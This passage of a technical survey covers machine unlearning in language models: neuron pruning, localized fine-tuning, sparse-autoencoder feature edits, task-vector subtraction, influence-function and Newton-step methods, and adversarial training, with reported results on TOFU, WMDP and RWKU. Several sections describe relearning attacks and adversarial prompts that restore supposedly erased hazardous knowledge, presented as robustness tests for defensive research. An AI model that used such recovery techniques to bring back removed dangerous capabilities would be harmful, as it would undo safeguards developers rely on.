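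A neuron is one such entry, with $a_i$ as its activation. A component is a larger block, such as a whole feed-forward layer or an attention head (which moves information between tokens). Neurons are awkward units for unlearning because one neuron can respond to several unrelated subjects, and knowledge of a subject can be spread across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate these subjects. It is trained to rewrite a vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from a much larger set. Each direction is called a feature and ideally stands for one recognizable concept.

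### Pruning neurons

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, delete the neurons that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set. In their main experiments, the importance $I(\mathcal{D},n)$ of neuron $n$ to a dataset is its average absolute activation there, and its score is

$$\text{Score}(n)=\frac{I(\mathcal{D}_f,n)}{I(\mathcal{D}_r,n)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ again prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on computer code and 0.1 on ordinary text scores about 6. One that averages 0.6 on both scores about 1. The procedure sets the weights of the top 2 percent to zero, recomputes the scores and repeats, because other parts of a network sometimes take over from deleted ones. It needs no gradients and ran on a single graphics card.

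In an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights, reducing accuracy on code by about 35 percent also reduced accuracy on general text by 5 percent. Reducing accuracy on code by 80 percent reduced accuracy on general text by 20 percent, which is a large loss even for removing a skill as broad as programming. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from ordinary text.

Results also varied between models. In the OPT model with 1.3 billion weights, pruning feed-forward neurons produced a gap of up to 59.6 points between the accuracy lost on code and on general text, while pruning attention neurons produced a gap of at most 28.4 points. In a similar Pythia model, the largest gaps were nearly equal, at 46.2 and 46.6 points. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect the difference comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches neurons off, which was used for OPT but not Pythia.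 They did not test whether further training restores a pruned skill.

Other methods score neurons or weights by gradients. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models*, DEPN finds neurons tied to private data by adding up gradients. *SIMU* (2025) notes that most work of this kind used fill-in-the-blank models such as BERT, so it may not carry over to models that write text. MemFlex, from *To Forget or Not* (2024), trains only regions where the gradient for the forget set is large and points away from the gradient for the retain set. In the LACUNA experiments, MemFlex forgot less than SimNPO and was no better at targeting the right weights.

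### Training only the layers that look up a fact

A component can matter to an answer without storing the fact behind it. Causal tracing, a common way to locate facts, runs a model on clean and corrupted versions of a prompt, swaps activations between the runs one component at a time, and records how much the answer changes. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that this tends to pick out the wrong components. When a prompt asks for an athlete's sport, early feed-forward layers look up facts about the athlete and add them to the activation. Later components extract the sport and put it into the form the prompt requires. Changing the later components may block one form of answer but leave the fact available for others.

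To find the lookup layers, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. In Gemma-7B, accuracy rose between layers 2 and 7. They then trained only the feed-forward parts of the lookup layers. The forget loss was based on $\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct sport. Like NPO's loss, it has little effect on the model once $p$ is small. Two retain losses protected facts about other athletes and performance on general text.

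The table gives accuracy in percent after the model unlearned which athletes play basketball. Attribution patching is a faster approximation of causal tracing.

| Part of the network trained | Forgotten facts, original prompt | Forgotten facts, multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Components from causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Components from attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
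| All feed-forward layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole network | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

Attribution patching appeared to work perfectly on the original prompt but failed when the format changed. The advantage of the lookup layers over the whole network is much smaller. Both models already chose the right answer less often than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, and their MMLU scores differ by 1.8 points.

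Guo and colleagues tested relearning on a related task, using models they had trained to give false sports for athletes. They retrained each model on half of the true facts and tested it on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 percent of the tested facts if causal tracing had guided the original training, and about 20 percent if that training had targeted the lookup layers. However, Guo and colleagues call the results of training the whole network, or even randomly chosen components, competitive with those for the lookup layers. The experiments are strong evidence against using causal tracing as a guide, but only moderate evidence for localization. Finding the lookup layers also took manual analysis, and the classifier technique works only when the answers fall into a few categories.

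### Editing features with PISCES

PISCES, from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edits the value vectors directly and involves no training of the language model. It takes an existing sparse autoencoder, trained on the outputs of the feed-forward layers. Because those outputs are sums of value vectors, the same autoencoder can also break a single value vector into features. The method has four steps:

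1. Multiply each feature's direction by the matrix that produces the logits, and keep features whose top or bottom tokens mostly belong to the concept. For Greek culture, one such feature promotes "Greek", "Greece" and their equivalents in other languages. A person checks the list, which takes under a minute.
2. Pass every value vector through the autoencoder, and select those in which a chosen feature reaches at least a share $\tau$ of its maximum, $\hat m_f$.
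3. In each selected vector, replace the feature's strength with $-\mu\,\hat m_f$. The sign flips where the feature, or the neuron using it, works by suppression.
4. Convert the result back into an ordinary vector and write it into the model.

Suppose a feature's maximum is 2, $\tau$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 10. Any value vector where the feature has a strength of 1 or more then has that strength set to −20. A neuron that used to promote Greek words would now strongly suppress them, which is closer to reversing the knowledge than to deleting it.

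Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf, ancient Rome, guns and uranium, one at a time from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared PISCES with RMU, ELM (which makes the model imitate a novice) and two fact-editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit. MEMIT rewrites listed facts in selected feed-forward layers, and AlphaEdit adds a constraint that keeps its changes away from directions used by preserved facts. For each concept, they tried 100 settings of each method and chose the best using a separate set of questions.

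Another language model graded the answers to 50 questions about each concept. The researchers also asked about neighbouring subjects, such as *The Lord of the Rings* for Harry Potter. To measure relearning, they trained the edited models on text about the concept after filtering the answers out of the text. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the original model's score, with Gemma first and Llama second.

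| Method | Erased concept (lower is better) | Neighbouring subjects | MMLU | Erased concept after relearning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 / 24.5 | 38.0 / 58.7 | 56.9 / 92.8 | 52.1 / 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 / 73.6 | 40.1 / 77.2 | 57.0 / 80.7 | 79.5 / 102.3 |
| ELM | 15.0 / 21.2 | 53.9 / 71.1 | 89.3 / 98.2 | 85.4 / 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 / 8.3 | 77.2 / 86.7 | 92.3 / 99.3 | 79.4 / 93.2 |
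| PISCES | 14.3 / 7.7 | 84.1 / 87.6 | 97.2 / 99.4 | 51.5 / 65.4 |

On Llama, RMU nearly matches PISCES except on the relearning test, where PISCES scored 65.4 and RMU scored 93.2 (lower is better). Even so, PISCES lost most of its effect. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning about as well as PISCES, but it also damaged much of the model's general knowledge. PISCES's wrong answers tend to be fluent. When asked for the first name of Draco Malfoy's father, the Gemma model edited with PISCES answered "Lionel" instead of "Lucius", while the RMU model produced rambling text about riddles.

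PISCES can erase only what the autoencoder has captured. The researchers found no feature in Gemma that clearly matched uranium, only broader ones for nuclear matters, and after erasure the model kept 37 percent of its original accuracy on uranium. For golf, they found nine well-matched features, and the model kept 4 percent. But good features did not guarantee lasting removal, since relearning brought accuracy back to 77 percent of the original for golf and only 42 percent for uranium.

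The autoencoder also reproduces vectors imperfectly, so every edit adds a small error, which is why PISCES leaves most value vectors unchanged. Erasing concepts with more selected features tended to reduce the model's general accuracy more. Erasing guns, which had 17 features, cut Gemma's MMLU score to 85 percent of the original. PISCES doesn't edit attention heads either, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite evidence that they store some knowledge.

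The PISCES paper estimates that erasing ten concepts from Gemma takes $5\times10^{14}$ arithmetic operations with PISCES and $2.8\times10^{16}$ with RMU. The PISCES figure excludes training the autoencoder, which the paper acknowledges adds significantly to the total. Gemma and Llama already had public autoencoders for every feed-forward layer, but a developer with a different model would have to train them first.

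### Choosing the layer for each input

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, look for the depth at which a model forms an answer rather than the weights that store it. They ran the same forget-set text through a model trained on TOFU's fictional authors and a model retrained without the forget-set authors. At one layer, they replaced the retrained model's activation for the latest token with the original model's. This raised the share of forget-set tokens that the retrained model predicted correctly from 61 percent to 100 percent. Because the retrained model's later layers had never trained on those authors, the original model's activation must already have determined the answer.

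The earliest layer from which this always works varied widely between tokens, which counts against RMU's use of one layer for everything. A developer who needs unlearning has no retrained model to borrow from, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens. This technique multiplies each layer's activation by the matrix that normally produces the final logits. TULIP takes the earliest layer $\hat\ell$ from which the unwanted token $t$ ranks first at every later layer. With $\tilde h$ for the activation there, after the usual rescaling, and $w_t$ for the token's row in that matrix, the forget loss is

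$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,t)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\left(\frac{\tilde h_{\hat\ell}(x)\cdot w_t}{\|\tilde h_{\hat\ell}(x)\|\,\|w_t\|}\right)^2\right].$$

It is zero when the activation is perpendicular to the token's direction. Each update can change every layer up to the boundary, so TULIP limits which layers change but not which neurons within them. A retain loss penalizes changes to the activations on other text at all layers.

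On the 10 percent task of TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B, TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the best alternative, and had the highest utility. With a smaller, 3-billion-weight Llama model, TULIP scored 0.16 and another method scored 0.37. Choosing the layer for each input also helped older methods. On the 5 percent task, it raised RMU's forget quality from 0.09 to 0.39 at almost the same utility, though this was a single run.

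The results on WMDP are less convincing. TULIP cut Zephyr's biology accuracy to 37.0 percent, compared with 45.2 percent for RMU. But Li and colleagues had already cut it to 31.2 percent with RMU in 2024, with less damage to its MMLU score, so Kim and colleagues probably compared TULIP with a poorly tuned RMU.

### Does finding the knowledge tell a developer where to intervene?

All of these methods assume that knowledge is stored in a part of the network small enough to target. Boglioni and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that attribution methods pick out largely the same neurons for different memorized passages. They concede that ordinary networks may not store memories in one place, and suggest that developers confine sensitive data to chosen weights during training.

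Knowing accurately where a model stores a fact may not show where best to unlearn it. Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, planted 36 synthetic facts in known sets of weights and built a score that identified those sets almost perfectly. The weights that stored a fact were the better place to unlearn it in only 17 cases. Training small add-on matrices gave the better result in 35 of the 36. The best place also depends on the forget loss. When the researchers chose equally large sets of weights for NPO and for SimNPO on TOFU data, the two sets had only about a quarter of their weights in common.

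They therefore rank weights by the predicted effect of the planned update, rewarding forgetting and penalizing damage elsewhere. This method beat other ways of selecting weights in 19 of 20 comparisons on the TOFU data, though several margins were close to zero. The results are consistent with LACUNA, where the storage weights worked well, but they mean a developer can't assume those weights are the best ones to change.

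A fair test of precision would vary only which weights are edited. Qian and colleagues hold the forget loss, optimizer, data order, number of editable weights and scoring fixed. The test also needs a random set of weights of the same size and kind as a control, because training fewer weights might itself limit the damage. A comparison with training the whole network can't keep the number of weights equal, so it is fairer to compare side effects at equal levels of forgetting, across several question formats and after relearning.

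Equal tuning is just as important. When Guo and colleagues edited 16 facts in Gemma-7B at their highest learning rate, accuracy on the facts to preserve was 9 percent after training the whole network and 70 percent after training the lookup layers. At a rate twenty times lower, the figures were 99 and 98 percent. A comparison at one shared learning rate could therefore show a large advantage for localization or none. Guo and colleagues tuned three of their options separately, including the whole network, but reused those settings for the rest. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried the same number of settings for every method, but RMU, ELM and the two fact editors normally change only selected layers or small add-on matrices, so the comparison doesn't show how PISCES would perform against well-tuned training of the whole network.

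## Computing the weight change: task vectors and influence functions

Most unlearning methods train a model until some loss or test score looks right, and the developer has to decide when to stop. Another approach is to estimate how the unwanted data changed the weights and undo that change. If the estimate were exact, the result would match a model retrained without that data. This approach also takes only one subtraction or a few large steps.

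A task vector is the weight change measured after extra training on the unwanted material. Influence functions calculate the change from the slope and curvature of the loss.

### Subtracting a task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tune a copy of the original model on the unwanted material, so that the copy gets better at it. The task vector $\tau$ is the copy's weights minus the original weights $\theta_0$. They then move the original model the other way:

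$$\tau=\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_0,\qquad \theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_0-s\,\tau,$$

where they choose the scale $s$ by testing on separate data. Suppose a model has three weights, $(1.0,\,0.5,\,-0.2)$, and fine-tuning on toxic comments moves them to $(1.4,\,0.7,\,-0.1)$. The task vector is $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.1)$. With $s=0.5$, the new weights are $(0.8,\,0.4,\,-0.25)$.

Ilharco and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, using online comments rated as highly toxic. A classifier labelled 1,000 outputs from each model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

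| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | over $10^{10}$ |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |

Subtracting the task vector removed five-sixths of the toxic outputs with little loss of fluency, while gradient ascent destroyed the model. The random vector had no effect, so the task vector's direction matters. Subtraction also worked on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Average accuracy on eight unwanted image tasks fell from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, and accuracy on a general image test fell from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. A random vector caused the same drop on the general test, so changing the weights at all may cause it.

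These are broad skills, and subtraction may not work on something as narrow as one novelist's genre. A task vector measures how further training would change the finished model, which may differ from how the original training changed it. If the model has already memorized a passage, its loss on that passage is close to zero, so further training barely changes the weights and the vector may be mostly noise.

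### When the vector carries general skills

Fine-tuning on toxic comments also trains a model in English and in the style of online comments, so subtracting the task vector removes some of those skills too. Ilharco and colleagues found that the vectors for different tasks are usually close to perpendicular, but less so for similar tasks, such as reading digits in two kinds of image.

*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that, because of this overlap, plain subtraction could not effectively reduce toxicity in Llama-2-7B without harming reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's method computes vectors from seven other fine-tuned models, trained on material such as physics books and Roman novels, and removes the components they share with the toxicity vector. Subtracting what remained of the toxicity vector reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control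 tasks.

In the three-weight example, suppose fine-tuning on polite comments gives the vector $v=(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)$. The simplest way to remove the shared part is to subtract the projection of $\tau$ onto $v$:

$$\tau'=\tau-\frac{\tau\cdot v}{v\cdot v}\,v=(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.1)-0.5\,(0,\,0.4,\,0.2)=(0.4,\,0,\,0).$$

The edited weights are now $(0.8,\,0.5,\,-0.2)$, and the two weights that help with polite comments stay as they were.

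Lizzo and Heck describe two methods that try to separate what the model should unlearn from what it should keep. Ethos splits a task vector into principal components and subtracts only those associated with the unwanted behaviour. Their own method, UNLEARN, trains one layer at a time to find the main directions a task uses in the weights. It then removes from those directions their projection onto the directions of a similar task that the model should keep. Both methods depend on the choice of comparison tasks. If dangerous virology shares most of its directions with ordinary virology, excluding the shared part from what is unlearned would protect both.

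### The Newton step

Influence functions start from the definition of the retrained model. Let $F(\theta)$ be the total prediction loss on the forget set and $R(\theta)$ the total on the rest of the training data. The original weights $\theta_0$ minimize $F+R$, and the retrained weights minimize $R$ alone. The slope of $F+R$ is zero at $\theta_0$, so $\nabla R(\theta_0)=-\nabla F(\theta_0)$. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

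$$R(\theta_0+\Delta)\approx R(\theta_0)+\nabla R(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight. Each entry gives the change in one weight's gradient when another weight moves. If $R$ curves upward in every direction, the approximation is lowest where its slope, $\nabla R(\theta_0)+H\Delta$, is zero:

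$$\Delta=-H^{-1}\nabla R(\theta_0)=H^{-1}\nabla F(\theta_0).$$

This is a Newton step. Without $H^{-1}$, it would be a gradient ascent step on the forget set. The inverse Hessian shortens the step in directions where $R$ curves steeply, because even a small move there would harm retained knowledge, and lengthens it where $R$ is nearly flat. Training with a retain loss accounts for these directions only gradually, from small batches of text.

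Suppose a model has one weight, with loss $R=2(\theta-3)^2$ on the retained data and $F=(\theta-6)^2$ on the data to be forgotten. Training on both gives $\theta_0=4$, where $\nabla F=-4$ and the Hessian of $R$ is $H=4$. The Newton step is $H^{-1}\nabla F=-1$, which moves the weight to 3, the value that retraining on the retained data alone would give. One step reaches this value exactly because $R$ is quadratic.

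*SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives the classic influence-function version. This version computes how fast the minimum starts to move as the forget set's weight in the training loss falls, then assumes this rate holds until the weight is zero. The formula has the same form but uses the Hessian of all the training data. In the example, that Hessian is 6 and the step ends at 3.33.

### Why the formula fails on a language model

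A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with $4.9\times10^{19}$ entries, which would take about 100 million terabytes to store at two bytes each. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) notes that the number of operations in a direct calculation grows with the cube of the number of weights. For this model, that means roughly $3\times10^{29}$ operations.

The derivation also assumes that $\theta_0$ is a minimum and that $H$ has an inverse, and these assumptions fail. In *How to Cure Newton for Unlearning Neural Networks?*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the Hessian of a Llama-2 model on TOFU. Most directions had curvature close to zero, and some had negative curvature, so the model was not at a minimum. A Newton step divides the gradient in each direction by its curvature. A gradient component of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.001 would give a step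 of 100, far outside the region where the Taylor expansion is accurate.

In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) raise a more basic objection. A model with enough weights can fit every retained example perfectly, which makes the gradient of $R$ zero. The formula then gives a step of zero, and the model forgets nothing. The original and retrained models both minimize $R$, so minimizing $R$ is not enough to identify the retrained one. No model fits all its pretraining data perfectly, but a model fine-tuned on TOFU's 4,000 answers comes close to fitting those answers perfectly.

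### SOUL: a diagonal estimate and many steps

Jia and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the Hessian, one curvature value per weight, and replace the single step with many small ones. Their method, SOUL, uses an existing optimizer called Sophia:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t\pm\eta\,\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{m_t}{\max\{c\,h_t,\;\epsilon\}},\,1\right).$$

Here $m_t$ and $h_t$ are running averages of the gradient and the estimated curvature, and Sophia estimates the curvature with little computation by squaring gradients. The constant $c$ scales the curvature, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The sign is plus to raise the loss on the forget set and minus to lower it on the retain set. Clipping limits each weight's change to the step size $\eta$. With a gradient of 0.1, a scaled curvature of 0.5 gives a ratio of 0.2, while a scaled curvature of 0.01 gives 10, which clipping reduces to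 1.

SOUL changes the optimizer and works with any forget loss, so Jia and colleagues could compare it on the same objectives with first-order training, which uses gradients alone. The table gives their accuracy percentages for Llama-2-7B on the 10 percent task of TOFU.

| Objective and optimizer | Forgotten authors (lower is better) | Retained authors | Real authors | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
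| Original model | 85.3 | 85.8 | 89.0 | – |
| GradDiff, first-order | 72.8 | 76.5 | 71.0 | 30 |
| GradDiff, SOUL | 10.3 | 72.3 | 78.0 | 30 |
| Refusals, first-order | 37.0 | 82.8 | 90.0 | 30 |
| Refusals, SOUL | 28.8 | 82.8 | 90.0 | 31 |
| NPO, first-order | 16.0 | 80.8 | 85.0 | 32 |
| NPO, SOUL | 16.0 | 81.3 | 89.0 | 35 |

The gain is large for GradDiff, moderate for refusals and slight for NPO, which already slows its own updates as it forgets. SOUL took at most three minutes longer and should need about the same memory as the standard first-order optimizer, since both store two running averages per weight. On the Harry Potter books, most of the forgetting happened without SOUL. NPO alone cut the score for overlap between the model's continuations and the real text from 3.50 to 0.40, compared with 0.18 when it used SOUL.

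The GradDiff result is also weaker than it looks in the table. The model answered questions about forgotten authors with strings of brackets, and one answer about a retained author turned into brackets halfway through. Jia and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the weight on the retain loss for each combination, so the rows differ in more than the optimizer. They also counted a lower score on a membership inference test as better, but GradDiff with SOUL scored 0.22, far enough below the 0.5 expected from guessing to leak information about membership.

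In the SOUL paper's tests on TOFU, a single influence step did not make the model forget satisfactorily, so repetition seems to matter. SOUL's advantage may not carry over to hazardous knowledge. A 2026 reimplementation for WMDP lowered MMLU accuracy much more than RMU or ELM did for the same drop in biology accuracy.

### SCuReNewton: a limit on the length of the step

A common repair for a Hessian without an inverse is damping, which adds a constant $\gamma$ to the curvature in every direction. If $\gamma$ is too small, the step is still enormous, and if it is too large, the model hardly moves. In *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024) set it automatically by adding a cubic penalty to the Taylor expansion:

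$$\min_{\Delta}\;\nabla R(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta+\tfrac{L}{3}\|\Delta\|^3,$$

where $L$ reflects how quickly the Hessian changes as the weights move. Setting the slope to zero gives

$$\Delta=-\big(H+L\|\Delta\|\,I\big)^{-1}\nabla R(\theta_0),$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. This is a damped Newton step with $\gamma=L\|\Delta\|$, so the damping grows with the distance the weights move. Because $\Delta$ appears on both sides, the method has to search for the distance that makes them agree. The damping must also be large enough to outweigh any negative curvature.

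In one dimension, with $L=1$ and the same gradient of 0.1, the penalty shrinks the step from 100 to 0.32 where the curvature is 0.001, but leaves it at about 0.01 where the curvature is 10. The penalty therefore limits the step mainly where the plain formula fails.

SCuReNewton, which the 2026 paper calls CuReNUS, is the version for large models. It searches for the step without building the Hessian, using only products of the Hessian and a vector, computed on batches of data. A program can compute these products directly, much as it computes a gradient. The method needs extra memory for two numbers per weight. Bui and colleagues prove that it converges to a point where the retained loss is flat and has no strong downward curve. They acknowledge that matching the retrained model's loss is necessary for unlearning, but it may not be sufficient, given the objection by Block and colleagues.

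Since SCuReNewton minimizes the loss on retained data, its first-order counterpart is ordinary training on the retain set. Lu and colleagues ran both on the 10 percent task of TOFU with Llama-2-7B. The scores measure word overlap with the correct answers, and the best score is the one closest to the retrained model's.

| Method | Forget set | Retain set | Seconds | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
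| Original model | 0.91 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Retrained model | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1,224 | 55 |
| Ordinary training on the retain set | 0.77 | 0.89 | 254 | 55 |
| SCuReNewton | 0.29 | 0.27 | 540 | 113 |
| GradDiff | 0.42 | 0.60 | 55 | 96 |
| NPO | 0.29 | 0.32 | 137 | 70 |

SCuReNewton made the model forget far more than its first-order counterpart did, but the model also lost most of what it was supposed to keep, and the method took twice the time and memory. The loss of retained knowledge is strange because the method's objective is the loss on retained data, and it suggests that the steps were still too long. A combined score for closeness to the retrained model was 0.25 for SCuReNewton, 0.56 for ordinary training and 0.46 for the original model with no unlearning.

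On TOFU with Qwen3-8B, SCuReNewton took 1,551 seconds, slightly longer than retraining. On a larger set of paper abstracts, retraining took six times as long as SCuReNewton. Bui and colleagues report that their method performs about as well as the leading alternatives, including on language models. The later results don't support this, and a rival's poor tuning is unlikely to explain them because the two papers share four authors.

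### A fuller estimate of the curvature

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, argue that a diagonal estimate is too crude because it ignores all interactions between weights. Their method, K-FADE, is designed to find the step that raises the forget set's prediction loss most for a given change in the model's output on the retain set. They measure that change with the KL divergence, which for a small step $\Delta$ is about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}G\Delta$. $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature. The best direction is then $G^{-1}\nabla F$, the Newton step with $G$ in place of $H$.

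To make $G$ manageable, they treat each weight matrix separately and describe its curvature with two smaller tables, one for the matrix's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a 4,000 by 14,000 weight matrix, the two tables have about 212 million entries in total, while a single full table would have $3\times10^{15}$. Memory use grows in proportion to model size. In tests on models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, the time to estimate the curvature also grew roughly in proportion to model size.

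Eight steps of K-FADE on one graphics card cut Zephyr's accuracy on WMDP from 64.3 to 30.1 percent in biology and from 44.7 to 27.7 percent in cybersecurity, about the same as RMU and ELM. MMLU accuracy fell from 58.4 to 57.2 percent, compared with 57.5 for RMU. K-FADE stayed closer to the original model on 30,000 everyday instructions, with a KL divergence of 0.029, compared with 0.053 for RMU and 0.067 for ELM. McKinney and colleagues used the published RMU and ELM models, so only K-FADE was tuned for this comparison. K-FADE still produces gibberish on some texts about viruses and hacking.

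On TOFU, a single step scored better than earlier methods on both forget quality and utility. McKinney and colleagues do not guarantee that the resulting model is close to the retrained one, because their derivation also relies on assumptions that neural networks violate.

Further training weakens K-FADE's effect, as it does with other methods. But the update is a difference between two sets of weights, like a task vector, so a developer can save it and add it to the model again after fine-tuning. The saved K-FADE update often still worked, and it did consistently better than saved updates from other methods. Reapplying the update is useful to a developer that controls all fine-tuning of its model, but not to one that has released the weights.

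## Making forgetting survive further training: adversarial training and distillation

Once a developer releases a model's weights, other people can train it further, which usually undoes the forgetting. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) briefly trained unlearned models on a tiny sample of the forget set. For models unlearned with gradient ascent or RMU, this closed an average of 74.7 percent of the gap between their scores on hazardous knowledge and the original model's. A sample that small can't have taught the subject from nothing, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

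Xu and colleagues call this suppression rather than removal. They also distinguish robustness, which concerns deliberate attempts to recover the knowledge, from persistence, which concerns ordinary later updates. A method may need both, because a customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data can unintentionally restore the knowledge.

Some researchers simulate recovery during unlearning and train the model to resist it. Others assume that the original weights will keep traces of the knowledge, so they train a new or partly erased network to copy the unlearned model's behaviour.

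### Simulating recovery in the activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) adds a small vector $\delta$ to the activations partway through the network. Write $h_\theta(x)$ for the activations that a prompt $x$ produces, $\tilde y$ for the text the model should no longer write, and $y$ for an acceptable response. An inner step finds the change that best restores the unwanted text, and an outer step trains the weights to give the acceptable response anyway:

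$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\ell\big(\tilde y\mid h_\theta(x)+\delta\big),\qquad \min_\theta\;\ell\big(y\mid h_\theta(x)+\delta^*\big).$$

The limit $\epsilon$ is needed because an unlimited vector could give the later layers almost any input, and no weights could resist that. The inner step improves $\delta$ with a few gradient steps, shortening it whenever its length exceeds $\epsilon$. Sheshadri and colleagues usually perturbed the activations of four evenly spaced layers at once, and only at the prompt's token positions.

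Suppose an unlearned model gives "Historical" a probability of 0.01 when asked about Carmen Montenegro's genre. A loss such as NPO is now small and barely changes the model. If the inner step finds a small $\delta$ that raises the probability to 0.6, the loss computed with $\delta$ in place is large again, and training continues. The hope is that one bounded change in the activations can represent many prompts and weight changes that would have a similar effect.

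LAT can be added to other methods. For gradient ascent, Sheshadri and colleagues used a gentler version with a loss based on $\log(1-p)$. For RMU, they kept the usual random target and perturbed the activations just before the layer RMU acts on. The table shows Zephyr-7B's accuracy in percent after relearning, with the original model's scores for comparison.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
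|---|---|---|
| Original model | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Gradient ascent, relearned | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, relearned | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| RMU, relearned | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU with LAT, relearned | 43.0 | 31.0 |

With LAT, relearning closed 59.9 percent of the gap on average, compared with 74.7 percent without it. LAT lowered RMU's scores by 1.2 points on MMLU and 2.1 points on AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied a lot. For example, RMU's gain of 7.3 points on biology is about the size of the standard errors of the two scores, which were 5.8 and 7.4.

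In 2025, Fan, Wang and colleagues tested RMU with and without LAT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not confirm the earlier gain. They found no consistent improvement from LAT, either after relearning or after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. They suggest that LAT makes the model robust only to changes close to those used in training, while the loss remains uneven further away. Given how noisy the original result was, LAT's benefit to RMU may also have been small from the start.

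Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, apply the same two-level design to gradient ascent and NPO under the name latent adversarial unlearning (LAU). Their version of gradient ascent, AdvGA, solves

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_f}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa}\;\log p_\theta\big(y\mid h_\theta(x)+\delta\big)\Big],$$

where $y$ is now the answer to forget and $\kappa$ is the limit on $\delta$. AdvNPO computes the NPO loss from the answer's perturbed probability, which keeps up the pressure until the answer is unlikely even with $\delta$ added.

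They tested both on RWKU, a benchmark for making models forget real people such as Stephen King. In the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the overlap with correct answers was 76.9 for the people to forget and 87.6 for neighbouring facts. With a KL retain loss, NPO lowered these scores to 45.4 and 77.6, and AdvNPO lowered them to 19.5 and 69.4. AdvNPO therefore produced far more forgetting than NPO, but it also lowered the score on neighbouring facts by about 8 points more. Scores for reasoning, truthfulness and factual knowledge hardly changed.

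Perturbing early layers worked best, and perturbing late ones made little difference. Even a random $\delta$, with no inner search, improved forgetting, while too many search steps made it worse. Some of LAU's benefit may therefore come from noise rather than from finding the most damaging change. Yuan and colleagues measured robustness with adversarial prompts, which raised the score of a model trained without LAU almost twice as much as the score of a model trained with it. Prompts don't change the weights, so this test doesn't measure how well LAU withstands relearning.

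### Simulating recovery in the weights

Relearning changes the weights, so a more direct rehearsal would change them too. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, do this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that other researchers developed to help models generalize. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\;L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

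Here $\delta$ is a change to the weights with a length of at most $\rho$. For a short step, the forget loss changes by about $\delta\cdot\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$, which is largest when $\delta$ points along the gradient at full length. The inner problem then needs no search:

$$\delta^*=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)}{\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|},\qquad L_{\text{forget}}(\theta+\delta^*)\approx L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla L_{\text{forget}}(\theta)\|.$$

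Each update moves the weights a short step toward remembering the forget set, computes the gradient of the forget loss there, and applies that gradient to the weights from before that step. This requires one extra gradient calculation on the forget set per update.

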